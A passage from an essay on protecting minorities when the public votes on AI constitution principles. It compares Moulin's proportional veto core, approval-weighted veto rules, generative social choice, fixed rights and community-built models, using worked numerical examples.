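Polis uses an algorithm to decide which groups have a veto, and Remesh leaves that decision to the organisers. A third approach gives every set of voters blocking power in proportion to its size. The 50 blind participants would then only have to agree about the statement that affects them, without an algorithm or organiser first identifying them as a group.

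The idea comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces it to a procedure that Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter proposes one option, the status quo is added as another, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least. One option remains, and it is no voter's least favorite. In 1981 Hervé Moulin extended the idea from single voters to coalitions of any size.

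### Moulin's proportional veto core

Suppose that $n$ voters each rank $m$ options from best to worst. A coalition $T$ blocks an option $x$ if its members all prefer every option in some set $S$ to $x$, and

$$\frac{|S|}{m} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of options in the set and $|T|$ the number of voters in the coalition. A coalition with 40% of the voters must therefore agree that more than 60% of the options are better than $x$. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks. Peters (2023), in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, describes the aim as letting any fraction of the voters veto the same fraction of the options.

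Ianovski and Kondratev give an example that fits groups A and B. The 600 people in A rank three options in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, and the 400 in B rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. Majority rule selects $a$. But B can block $a$, because its members prefer 2/3 of the options to $a$, which is more than the 0.6 share of voters outside B. All 1,000 voters prefer $b$ to $c$, which rules out $c$. A cannot block $b$, because its members prefer only 1/3 of the options to $b$, which is less than the 0.4 share of voters outside A, so $b$ is the only option left.

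Whether $b$ is the better choice depends on what the vote is for. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that a president whom 60% of the public opposed would achieve little, which favours $a$. If the options are times for a meeting, $b$ is better because most people could attend. A vote about an AI model that both groups have to use is more like the vote on a meeting time.

### Striking out one option at a time

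A thousand voters can form more than $10^{300}$ coalitions, too many to check one by one. Ianovski and Kondratev found a fast way to calculate the whole core. Vote by veto, a procedure much like Mueller's, finds one option in it.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Strikes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e, b, c, d, a | a |
| 2 | b, e, c, d, a | d |
| 3 | d, b, e, c, a | c |
| 4 | a, c, d, e, b | b |

Voter 2 would also have struck out $a$, but it is already gone, so Voter 2 strikes out $d$ instead. Voter 4 must then choose between $b$ and $e$ and strikes out $b$, leaving $e$, although the other three voters all rank $b$ first or second. Voter 4 can block $b$ because Voter 4 is a quarter of the electorate and prefers four fifths of the options to it.

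The survivor is always in the core. Suppose that a coalition $T$ could block it because all its members preferred every option in $S$. Each member struck out an option while the survivor was still available, so each struck out something they liked even less. None of those $|T|$ options can be in $S$, and neither can the survivor. With $n+1$ options in total, at most $n-|T|$ remain for $S$, and

$$\frac{n-|T|}{n+1} \le 1-\frac{|T|}{n},$$

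so $S$ is too small for a block.

When the core contains several options, the order of voting can decide which one wins. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this with veto by consumption, in which all voters wear down their lowest-ranked remaining option simultaneously and at the same speed, and the last option left wins.

A small change in the electorate can greatly change the core. If a fifth voter joins the example and ranks the options $c$, $a$, $d$, $b$, $e$, no voter can block an option alone, since 4/5 is not more than 1 − 1/5. Only $a$ is blocked, because three voters rank it last, and the core grows from one option to four.

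Moulin also proved that, if some option must always survive, a coalition of $s$ voters can have the power to block at most a share $s/n$ of the options. Suppose 1,000 people form ten groups of 100, and each group ranks a different one of ten options last. If a tenth of the voters could always block a tenth of the options, all ten would fail. This is why the definition requires strictly more than $1-|T|/n$.

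The group veto on Polis far exceeds this limit, since A and B could use it to reject every statement on the list. Moulin's limit applies only if at least one statement has to pass, and a developer with other rules to fall back on may not need any to pass.

### What 30 people can block

Moulin designed the core for choosing a single winner, but a developer could use it as a filter and accept any statement that no coalition blocks. The next table assumes 1,000 voters who ranked 275 statements, the number in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The last column uses the earlier pass mark of 0.72 and assumes everyone outside the coalition supports the statement.

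| Coalition | Statements it can block under the core | Statements it can block under group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 in A | 164 | Any number |
| All 400 in B | 109 | Any number |
| 113 members of B | 31 | Any number |
| 50 blind participants, 30 in A and 20 in B | 13 | None |
| 30 undetected members of B | 8 | None |
| Any 4 people | 1 | None |

The core gives the 30 a small power to block principles. They can block one only if all of them rank it in their bottom 3%, which here means the last eight statements. They must also largely agree on what else belongs there, because a block requires 267 statements that all 30 prefer to the principle. They succeed if they all rank the principle last, but fail if each ranks it fifth from the bottom and no two of them share any of the four statements below it.

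The blind participants gain the most from this proposal. If they all rank the statement about pictures last, they block it without anyone having to know who is blind, even though they are spread across both groups and disagree about nearly everything else.

The core also limits the number of vetoes. Under group-aware consensus, 113 members of B can block every statement they dislike without giving anything up. Under the core they can block at most 31, so blocking a statement they mildly dislike may leave them unable to stop a worse one.

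However, this power depends on the length of the list. With 33 statements or fewer, the 30 can't block any. With 275, any four people who rank the same statement last can remove it, even if nearly everyone else wants it. Ianovski and Kondratev calculate that if many voters ranked a few options at random, the core would contain only half the options on average, though real opinions overlap more than random rankings do.

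Repetition also weakens a minority's blocking power. If supporters submit a principle in nine wordings, the 30 can block only eight. Moderators would have to remove near-duplicates before the vote, and their decisions about what counts as a duplicate would affect who can block what.

### Endless statements and the Habermas machine

Repetition is harder to control when a language model writes the statements, because it can produce any number of versions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts the core to this case. It starts from the Habermas machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), a system designed to help groups find a common position.

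Members of a group write down their opinions. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method uses the predicted rankings to select one. The system repeats this until it has four statements. The members then rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method selects the final one. Tessler and colleagues found that people who used the system moved towards a shared position.

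Chooi and colleagues object to the voting rule, the Schulze method. It compares options in pairs, and an option that beats each of the others always wins, so a majority of 51% can get its way whatever the other 49% think. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions noticeably influenced the winning statements, but this was an average over their experiments and does not guarantee any particular group influence.

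For example, suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it. Under the proportional veto core, any coalition of more than 1% of voters can block it if all its members prefer the neutral statements.

With endless statements it no longer makes sense to count them, so Chooi and colleagues use probability instead. Let $\mu(S)$ be the chance that the next statement the model writes belongs to the set $S$. A coalition $T$ blocks a statement if all its members prefer everything in $S$ to it, and

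$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon.$$

The margin $\epsilon$ is necessary because there may always be a better statement still to come, and coalitions would then block everything. But since $\mu(S)$ can't exceed 1, a coalition whose share of the voters is $\epsilon$ or less has no blocking power. The 30 can block a statement only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.03.

The model that writes the statements now helps determine who can block what. The 30 minority voters can block every statement that insults them if such insults make up one in a hundred of the model's statements, but not if they make up one in ten, because the minority's share of the voters entitles it to block only 3% of the model's output. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model, which has not yet had the training that turns it into an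 assistant and seems more politically moderate. Another option is to pick voters at random and have the model write from each one's point of view. Either way, the developer's choice of model takes on some of the importance that the choice of groups has on Polis.

Chooi and colleagues' method draws a large sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that person's least favourite of those remaining. The number of statements required grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$ and does not depend on the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

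With $\epsilon = 0.02$, about 150 statements give a 95% chance that at least one is acceptable to every coalition. Their formula requires about 340,000 statements and nearly as many vetoes to identify such a statement with the same confidence, so a guarantee that covers very small minorities would be very demanding. Even with that many, the 30 could block only what they all place in the bottom 1%.

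Far smaller samples worked well in their experiments. For each of six political topics, they had a language model play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each person and rank all 100 statements on each person's behalf. They then ran several voting rules on a random sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, and tested each winner against all 100 voters and all 100 statements. They measured the smallest $\epsilon$ at which no coalition could block the winner, so lower numbers are better.

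| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0142 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0108 |

Veto by consumption should do well on this measure, because it always selects from the core of its sample. More surprisingly, plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. The Schulze method did about ten times worse than veto by consumption on most topics, but its winners were still close to the core, so the majority in these tests seldom imposed anything as extreme as the insult in the example. The voters were simulated, but the rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections.

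Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write compromise statements, which worked fairly well with the mixed population. When they used only conservative voters and gave the model only the topic, its statements on abortion scored 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement (lower scores are better). Describing the voters to the model improved the score to 0.11, while veto by consumption scored 0.001. A developer who has a model guess what people have in common may therefore get a poor answer when the public differs from the model's assumptions.

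### Three reasons to refuse consent

An AI constitution has no natural number of principles, and a proposal that is merely the best of a bad list should not become one. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, therefore drop the requirement that something must survive. Voters rate the options and also mark which ones they find acceptable, and the rule may accept all of them, some or none. The authors give three reasons for rejecting an option:

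- too few people approve of it;
- it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority;
- a clearly better option is available.

For the second reason, they define the Disapproval Veto Core, which uses Moulin's condition except that nobody can help block an option they approve of. This prevents people who find most of the list acceptable from blocking a statement merely because they like the others more.

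The Disapproval Veto Core takes no account of how much support an option has, so it can accept one that hardly anyone approves of if its opponents disagree about what would be better. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core deals with this by comparing the objectors with the option's supporters instead of the whole public. Let $s_c$ be the number of people who approve of option $c$. A coalition $T$ of people who disapprove of $c$ blocks it if

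$$\frac{|T|}{s_c} > 1 - \mu(S),$$

where $S$ is again the set of options that all of them prefer, and $\mu(S)$ is its share of the list. If more people disapprove than approve, the left side is above 1, and they block the option even if they agree on nothing else. If everyone outside a coalition of $s$ people approves, the coalition can block a share of $s/(n-s)$.

| Coalition, out of 1,000 | Share it can block under Moulin's core | Share it can block under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
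|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 3.1% |
| 400 | 40% | 66.7% |
| 500 | 50% | 100% |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core gives small minorities almost nothing and a coalition close to half the public a great deal. But it treats the statement about holidays, which failed with 752 supporters, much better than group-aware consensus does. The other 248 people could together block the statement only if they all placed it in roughly their bottom third. Thirty of them could block it if they all placed it in their bottom 4%. Mild disagreement would not be enough, so B would probably get its principle.

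Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, of which OpenAI's CoVal is the closest to AI principles. In each of its 319 cases, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. The Disapproval Smith Set in the table is the researchers' rule for the third reason. After adjusting for disapproval, it keeps the options that match or beat every other option in head-to-head votes, either directly or through a chain of such results.

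| Rule | Accepted an answer without majority approval (of 319) | Accepted an answer that a coalition could block under the Disapproval Veto Core (of 319) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 0 | 50 |
| Disapproval Veto Core | 52 | 0 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 0 | 0 |
| Disapproval Smith Set | 7 | 0 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core scores zero on both measures by design. The other rules' failures are more informative because they show that the problems arise in practice. Majority approval overrode a coalition with a strong shared objection in nearly one case in six. The Disapproval Veto Core failed more often on the other real-world data, accepting options without majority support in all nine sets of election surveys, all 60 cases about who should receive a kidney, and all 60 about how a self-driving car should behave. The remaining dataset was synthetic.

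None of the first three rules in the table deals with the third reason. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one answer had everyone's approval, yet each of these rules, in at least 132 of those cases, also accepted an answer that somebody rejected. Applying the Disapproval Smith Set to the results of the Approval-Weighted Veto Core satisfies all three requirements. A constitution may not need the third requirement, because two principles on different subjects don't really compete.

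CoVal also can't show how well a very small minority would do. Each case has only four answers, so a coalition needs more than a quarter of the voters to block one under the Disapproval Veto Core. A minority of 3% would have had no blocking power in any of the 319 cases.

### Using approvals instead of rankings

Few people would rank 275 statements. Chooi and colleagues' most efficient method of finding an option in the core through pairwise comparisons would require roughly 900 comparisons from each person, while participants in Huang and colleagues' experiment cast an average of 38 votes. Organisers could use a model to predict the missing rankings, but the core depends heavily on which statements people rank at the very bottom, so a few wrong predictions there could create or remove a veto.

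*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows why developers can't simply convert the agree and disagree votes that Polis already collects into rankings, although using those votes would be easier. Three voters might approve of $b$ and $c$, $b$ and $d$, and $c$ and $d$, respectively. If the conversion happens to place $a$ third in each ranking, their last choices are $d$, $c$ and $b$. Each voter can block one option, so the core selects $a$, the only option that none of them approves of.

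The Approval-Weighted Veto Core excludes $a$, but it also lets each voter block the option they ranked last, so nothing passes. In a larger version of the example, Dong and colleagues show that the rule can reject options that all but one voter approved. They suggest that some applications may need less than proportional protection for minorities.

Halpern and colleagues instead base a voter's power on flexibility, the share of the options that the voter approves. If each member of a group approves at least a share $f$ of the options, and the group makes up more than $1-f$ of the voters, then at least one member should approve the winner. Unlike in Moulin's core, the members need not approve the same options.

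Their rule gives each voter $m$ points to divide equally among the options they reject, and the option with the fewest points wins. The $n$ voters hand out at most $nm$ points across the $m$ options, so the average is at most $n$ points per option, and the winner has no more than the average. Someone who approves at least a share $f$ of the options gives at least $1/(1-f)$ points to each one they reject. At most $(1-f)n$ of these voters can therefore oppose the winner, which is the guarantee. Ordinary approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins, gives a weaker guarantee. With $f = 0.5$, it protects only groups with more than two thirds of the voters, compared with half under the new rule.

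The 30 still have little power. To be sure of blocking a principle, each of them would have to approve more than 97% of the statements, rejecting at most eight of the 275. The rule also rewards people who hide their other objections. Someone who rejects only one statement gives it 275 points, the same as 55 people combined who each reject a fifth of the list. Halpern and colleagues hope this will encourage voters to be open-minded, but they accept that approving many options does not always show flexibility, since one political party may simply have put forward more candidates than another.

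### Choosing a whole list

A constitution contains many principles, and they all apply at once. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, compare this situation with a university department that adopts ten binding rules for supervising PhD students. It is little comfort to a lecturer that two of the rules are excellent if several others are intolerable. They therefore extend Moulin's core to lists of a fixed length $k$, giving each voter a veto power of just under

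$$\frac{m-k+1}{n}.$$

With $k=1$, this is Moulin's original rule. If the developer wants 50 principles from 275 statements, the 30 can keep out six statements instead of eight. If the developer wants 250, the 30 can't keep out any, because nearly all the statements have to be included.

An example from Aziz and colleagues shows how little proportional blocking power may protect a lone dissenter. Six voters choose three options out of six. Five prefer $a$ and $b$ to $c$, $d$ and $e$, and two rank $f$ last. Every acceptable list contains $a$, $b$ and one of $c$, $d$ and $e$. The sixth voter ranks $b$ fifth and $a$ last, so they get their two least favourite options and one of their three favourites.

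A developer can find such a list by choosing an option from the core, removing it from the rankings and repeating until the list is full. Checking somebody else's list is much harder. Aziz and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. A minority that suspected the developer of ignoring its veto might therefore struggle to prove it, although one particular coalition's claim is easy to check.

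All these rules can leave everyone else much worse off. One way to measure this is to treat voters and options as points in space, where a voter's loss is the distance to the chosen option. A rule that uses only rankings can't always find the option with the lowest total loss. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, notes that the best such rules never select an option with more than three times that loss. For the proportional veto core with $m$ options, the worst case is $2m-1$ times, or 549 times with 275 options. The worst case is unlikely in practice, but it reflects a weakness of the rule, since four people can remove a statement that the other 996 rank first.

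The plurality veto core weights each option by its share of first places, which lowers the worst case to three. The 30 could then block a principle only if the options they prefer to it held more than 97% of all first places, so they could not block one that even 4% of the public ranked first. Rossi describes intermediate rules that count how often an option appears among people's top few choices and trade off minority protection against majority power.

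People could also misreport their views. Dong and colleagues assume voters are honest and leave open what happens if they aren't. Four people who only slightly dislike a popular principle could all rank it last and remove it from the list of 275. They could then no longer use that power to block a worse principle, but they would lose nothing if no other principle on the list threatened them.

Like the group veto, proportional blocking power does not help a minority get a principle adopted, and the aims of blocking and adoption can conflict. Halpern and colleagues compared their guarantee with justified representation, a standard for lists of $k$ options. Under this standard, if at least $n/k$ of the $n$ voters approve the same option, the list should include something that at least one of them approves. The researchers prove that, for any $k$ greater than 1, no rule can always meet this standard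 and also give the best possible blocking guarantee at every level of flexibility.

Proportionality also treats all objections of the same rank alike. The 30 can block 3% of the list whether the statements they rank worst merely annoy them or would make the model useless to them. If ten statements would seriously harm them and nobody else objects, at least two will pass.

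## The proposal to protect minority interests outside the vote

Votes and rankings record what people think of a statement, but not what they stand to lose if it becomes a principle. Some critics conclude that no voting rule can reliably protect a minority, because votes leave out the most important information. They want developers to protect minorities by other means, alongside the vote or in place of it.

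### Two statements with the same votes

Suppose 120 of B's 400 members have been in prison or have a close relative who has. Someone proposes that the AI should tell people on parole to take any problem to their parole officer. This sounds sensible to most participants. The 120 know that an officer who hears about a problem may send the person back to prison, so they object, and so do 30 people in A.

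Suppose also that a different 120 members of B disapprove of same-sex marriage. They and 30 people in A object to a statement that the AI should help same-sex couples plan a wedding exactly as it helps other couples.

| | Agreement in A (600) | Agreement in B (400) | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole statement | 95% | 70% | 85% | 0.665 |
| Wedding statement | 95% | 70% | 85% | 0.665 |

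Both statements fail the pass mark of 0.72 and the minimum rule. The veto has kept out advice that could cause people on parole to lose their freedom, but also equal treatment for same-sex couples. Lowering the pass mark to 0.65 would let both statements in. The proportional veto core doesn't distinguish between them either, since each set of 120 can block a statement that all its members rank among the last 32 of 275.

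Rejecting a statement with 850 supporters and 150 opponents does less harm than adopting it only if each opponent would lose more than about 5.7 times as much from its adoption as each supporter would lose from its rejection. That is plausible for the parole statement but very hard to believe for the wedding statement, which requires nothing of the people who object to it. The 5.7 threshold can be calculated from the votes, but estimating how much each person would lose requires other information.

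One response is to let people cast more votes on the statements that matter more to them. Under quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and casting $v$ votes on one statement uses $v^2$ credits. With 100 credits, someone can cast one vote on each of 100 statements or ten votes on a single one. If the 120 people with experience of prison spend everything on the parole statement, they cast 1,200 votes against it, more than the 850 from supporters who spread their credits evenly. But opponents of same-sex marriage can do the same, and some of them feel strongly enough to do it, because quadratic voting measures how much people care about a principle rather than how much it would affect them.

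Another response is to ask people for their reasons. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, point out that a recorded choice between two AI answers can rest on unrelated or even conflicting reasons. In one of their examples, a user types a sentence containing nonsense words, and a person rating two replies prefers the longer one because, according to their written explanation, the shorter one sounded dismissive. Without that explanation, one would naturally conclude that the person likes detail.

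Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn such explanations, along with people's general statements about how AI should behave, into draft principles. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, although models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well on standard tests. Reasons would help to distinguish the parole objection from the wedding objection, but somebody still has to judge them, and people who dislike equal treatment can learn to give a more respectable reason. The method also favours general statements close to the centre of everything people wrote, so a concern that only 30 people mention would probably score low.

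Polis organisers could record some of what is at stake by including "meta-statements" such as "I currently own a cat", which describe the participant instead of making a proposal. Gelauff reports that the software sets these answers to zero when it forms groups. An organiser could ask participants whether they have been on parole and then look at how those who said yes voted, but their answers to that question would not help to place them in a group of their own.

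### Fixed rights

A developer can decide some questions before anyone votes by publishing a short list of protections, for example that the model must not treat people worse because of their religion, disability or sexuality. It would then reject any statement that conflicts with the list and adopt the protections regardless of the vote. The wedding statement would take effect despite its 150 opponents. Fixed rights can therefore secure protections as well as block harms, while a group veto can only block.

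Many countries protect minorities this way, with a constitution that lists rights and courts that can strike down laws that violate them. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down state bans on same-sex marriage that voters had approved in referendums. In Northern Ireland, a veto blocked same-sex marriage until the UK Parliament legalized it.

Critics of judicial review usually object that it lets unelected judges overrule the public on questions about which reasonable people disagree. The Supreme Court decided *Obergefell* five to four, so one changed vote would have reversed the result. Supporters reply that a right is of little use to a minority if a majority can vote it away.

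This objection is stronger for AI, because the developer that writes the list of rights may also interpret it and train the model. Courts are at least separate from the legislatures they restrain. Calhoun's doubts about written limits on power apply here too, since a developer could weaken a right by reinterpreting it, without the support of any majority.

Developers already make the final decisions about their published rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both sought outside views on theirs, but neither company gave a minority the power to require a protection. If a developer wrote a list of fixed rights itself and put only its remaining principles to a public vote, it would still decide the questions on which minorities are most vulnerable.

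Defenders of fixed rights can answer that the developer holds this power anyway, because it controls the defaults that apply when a statement fails. A published right at least gives people a definite standard to hold the developer to. The developer could also let an independent body write the list and rule on disputes, but it could ignore that body unless a law or contract bound it. Even court rulings can go unenforced, as *Sejdić and Finci* did in Bosnia.

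The public could also choose the rights. Buchanan and Tullock's argument would support requiring near-unanimity, but 120 determined opponents of same-sex marriage could then keep sexuality off the list. A bare-majority rule would be easier to satisfy, but it would leave the minority dependent on the majority again.

It is also hard to identify the right protections. A right to equal treatment would not obviously rule out the parole statement, since everybody on parole would get the same advice. To write a protection that did, drafters would need to know what can happen after a conversation with a parole officer.

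### Asking the people affected

The Second Life Project, a community for people returning to society after long prison sentences, supplied this kind of knowledge when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project. Its members explained that therapists who work for parole departments can pass conversations on to parole agents, and that standard advice often puts former prisoners at risk. They wanted an AI to recommend speaking to a lawyer before speaking to a parole officer. The Collective Intelligence Project thinks a panel of outside experts would probably not have identified this need.

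In a separate consultation, a developer would show draft principles to the people they are most likely to affect, ask what could go wrong, and revise the principles. It could do this before the vote, so that participants see better statements, or afterwards, to check the statements that passed and those that failed. Unlike a vote, a consultation can work with very few participants. For example, one former prisoner who explains how parole works may be enough to show that a popular statement is dangerous.

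The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes a similar effort in the United States involving kidney transplants. In the early 2000s, the system for allocating kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. People worried that this was unfair to the elderly and to some demographic groups, and that it neglected medical urgency. The organisers of a public consultation encouraged everyone affected to take part, and several rounds of feedback led to a new algorithm that weighs ten considerations. This is a good precedent for asking about stakes, but the people concerned were easier to find because they were on a waiting list, whereas an AI developer often doesn't know whom a principle will affect.

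The people a developer does identify may have little reason to take part. Pentland and Tsai (2024), in *Toward building deliberative digital media*, ask why members of marginalised communities should spend time, attention and money on mobile data to join discussions in which they have little influence. They suggest entering participants in a lottery, because research on voting found that such rewards raised turnout, especially among poorer people. They also say that a platform such as Polis could give participants more tickets if the policy they chose later proved popular. That would be a poor way to consult a minority, since it would pay people to predict what the majority wants instead of saying what they need.

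The form of the consultation can also exclude people. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the projects, interviewed several of the teams, and found that almost all the designs were variations on Polis, which they attribute to OpenAI's request for methods that could handle large numbers of people. They argue that no procedure is neutral. At British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, for example, the rules on evidence sidelined activists who wanted to argue about economics instead of safety.

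One of the ten teams, Inclusive AI, worked separately with disabled people in the United States and with people from the Global South. A chatbot moderated group discussions about the values an AI should follow, and participants then voted by ranking or by quadratic voting. The team found no significant difference between the two communities in satisfaction with the voting methods, but satisfaction did vary with how much participants had trusted AI beforehand. Moats and Ganguly suggest that people who distrust AI may need a human moderator. A chatbot could put off minorities whose distrust comes from bad experiences with automated systems, and these are the people a developer most needs to hear from.

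A consultation also gives participants no power over the result. The developer can consult former prisoners and still keep the parole statement, perhaps because 850 people voted for it. It could promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a community's advice, which would at least make rejecting that advice more embarrassing.

### Choosing several statements that represent different people

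A developer could choose a set of statements that together represent the public, even if some contradict each other, instead of requiring each statement to satisfy every group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for doing this with a language model, which can write new statements as well as select from those that participants submit.

They want a list of $k$ statements to represent $n$ people proportionally. The method assigns each person to one statement, and each statement gets about $n/k$ people. Let $u_i(x)$ be how well person $i$ thinks statement $x$ captures their view, and let $\omega(i)$ be the statement assigned to them. The list fails if there is a set $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, some other statement $x$ and a rating $\theta$ such that

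$$u_i(x) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

A group large enough to deserve a statement has a legitimate complaint if every member would rate some other statement higher than any member rates the one they got. Fish and colleagues say that a list satisfies balanced justified representation if it leaves no group with such a complaint.

With 100 people and five statements, the procedure looks for the statement with the highest minimum rating among any 20 people. It adds this statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the final list meets their standard if the language model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly.

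Real models don't do this perfectly, so the researchers tested how close GPT-4o came. They asked 100 US residents to explain their views on abortion and rate five sample statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and it put 86.7% of pairs with different ratings in the right order.

They next used the procedure to produce five statements from the same people's answers, and asked a new sample of 100 people to rate them. They then divided this sample into equal blocs and assigned one statement to each. Of the 100 people, 84 had rated their bloc's statement as capturing their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one had rated it below "well". This is an impressive result on a divisive subject, but it is weak evidence about small minorities. A minority of 3% would have about three members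 in such a sample, and all three could be among the 16 who gave lower ratings.

The size of the smallest minority the guarantee covers depends on the length of the list. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia let the organisers limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements, and entitle each set of people to its share of the words. The table applies both kinds of limit to a public of 1,000.

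| People who share a view | Statements the list needs before they can claim one | Words they can claim from a list of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 200 |
| 120 | 9 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 |
| 30 | 34 | 15 |

Fifteen words might be enough for the 30 if they need only one protection. But Fish and colleagues intend each statement to express a person's whole view of a subject, whereas a principle in a constitution usually covers one aspect of a model's behaviour. The 50 blind participants agree about pictures and disagree about most other things, so there may be no single statement that suits them all, and without one they have no claim under the guarantee. Even if they had a claim, satisfying one of the 50 would be enough to meet the guarantee.

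Minority concerns can go undetected here too. GPT-4o was poor at identifying people who could agree on a statement, so Fish and colleagues used clustering for that step. The language model summarised each person's answers as bullet points, and the software drew 50 of these at random and compared people by how well each person matched them. If 3% of people share a concern and devote a tenth of their bullet points to it, there is about an 86% chance that none of the 50 mentions it, and the clustering may then never group those people together. The formal guarantee covers every large enough set of people, but only if the model finds the right statements.

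Boehmer and colleagues deal with such errors by proving a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the model makes more mistakes. Their version did better than four alternatives on data from a Polis conversation and from drug reviews. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that language models' summaries of public deliberations can underrepresent minority views and can change with the order of the contributions. It also finds that language models' judgments of such summaries agree only weakly with people's.

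The best direct comparison with Polis is the randomised controlled trial in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024). It used a nationally representative sample to compare three ways of reducing a large online discussion to a few comments. The first was Polis's existing summary, based on clusters. The second, from social choice theory, aimed to cover all the perspectives. The third, from the study of argumentation, aimed to avoid putting contradictory comments in the same perspective. Participants judged how well each summary represented their concerns, and the social-choice method consistently did better than Polis's.

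Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a platform's own account of its successes. It supports replacing clusters with proportional representation when the aim is to summarise what people think. It is weaker evidence about protecting minorities, because a nationally representative sample contains few members of any small group, and participants can feel better represented on average even if those few feel less well represented. Venkat also cautions that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it is ready for real use.

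A summary can contain contradictory statements, but a model trained on them has to do something when they conflict. If the developers picked a principle at random for each revision, as Bai and colleagues did, and the 30 had one principle out of 34, it would guide about 3% of the revisions. A principle that contradicted it would guide as many in the opposite direction, so the result would be closer to a lottery than to protection. Proportional lists also don't distinguish between harm and intolerance. With nine statements, the 120 people who know the parole system and the 120 who oppose same-sex marriage would each be entitled to one.

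### Models written by communities

People with conflicting principles could instead have separate models. The Collective Intelligence Project tried this with the Second Life Project, a community of Sri Lankan journalists and one of Nigerian digital influencers. Members of each community proposed principles and voted on them through Polis, and group-aware consensus determined which ones entered that community's constitution.

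These communities could use an existing model instead of training one from scratch. When a user asks a question, the model compares it with the community's constitution and drafts an answer. It then checks the draft against the constitution's principles and revises it before the user sees it. The journalists asked for a model that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain AI policy with local examples. The influencers wanted theirs to respect Nigeria's cultural and religious norms and to recommend local solutions before outside ones. The former prisoners got the advice about lawyers that the public of 1,000 would probably have missed.

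All three communities finished their constitutions and started using their models, but many members soon stopped. The Collective Intelligence Project gives several reasons. People found it easy to agree on abstract values but hard to say what these should mean for a model's behaviour. Most people also use AI alone, and a shared model has to be more useful than an ordinary chatbot to keep them using it. The organisation now recommends starting with specific questions that existing models answer badly.

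Communities have minorities too, and group-aware consensus can miss them as easily in a public of 50 people as in one of 1,000. A former prisoner with unusual needs might have no more influence over the Second Life Project's model than over any other model.

Moats and Ganguly also favour smaller models for particular purposes. They criticise the assumption that the public should take part by adjusting one general model, because such models start from indiscriminate training data that already reflects social hierarchies. Their main example is Ubuntu-AI, another OpenAI-funded project, which designed an image generator with African artists. The generator would train only on work the artists had agreed to share, and would trace each image back to the artists it drew on so they could be credited and paid. These artists wanted changes to the training data and the business model, which a vote on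 principles would not have offered.

The main objection is that most people will still use the shared default. A former prisoner who has never heard of the Second Life Project will ask an ordinary chatbot for advice. Other people's models can affect minorities too. If a landlord uses AI to screen tenants, the rules of the landlord's model determine how it treats an applicant with a criminal record, and the applicant's model makes no difference. Separate models therefore work best for principles about how an AI should serve the people who wrote those principles. Opponents of same-sex marriage could have a model that reflects their views without much harm to anyone else, as long as they don't use it to handle bookings at a wedding venue.

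The Ubuntu-AI team proposes a "fractal" form of participation, in which communities deliberate in their own ways and pass their conclusions to a central process. A developer could add the former prisoners' advice to its default model as an instruction that applies only when a user is on parole. Few other participants would have a reason to object, because the model would answer them as before. This approach can't settle the wedding statement, because its supporters and opponents want different rules for the same couples. For that, the central process would still need a voting rule, a fixed right or a decision by the developer.

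## How finely to divide the public

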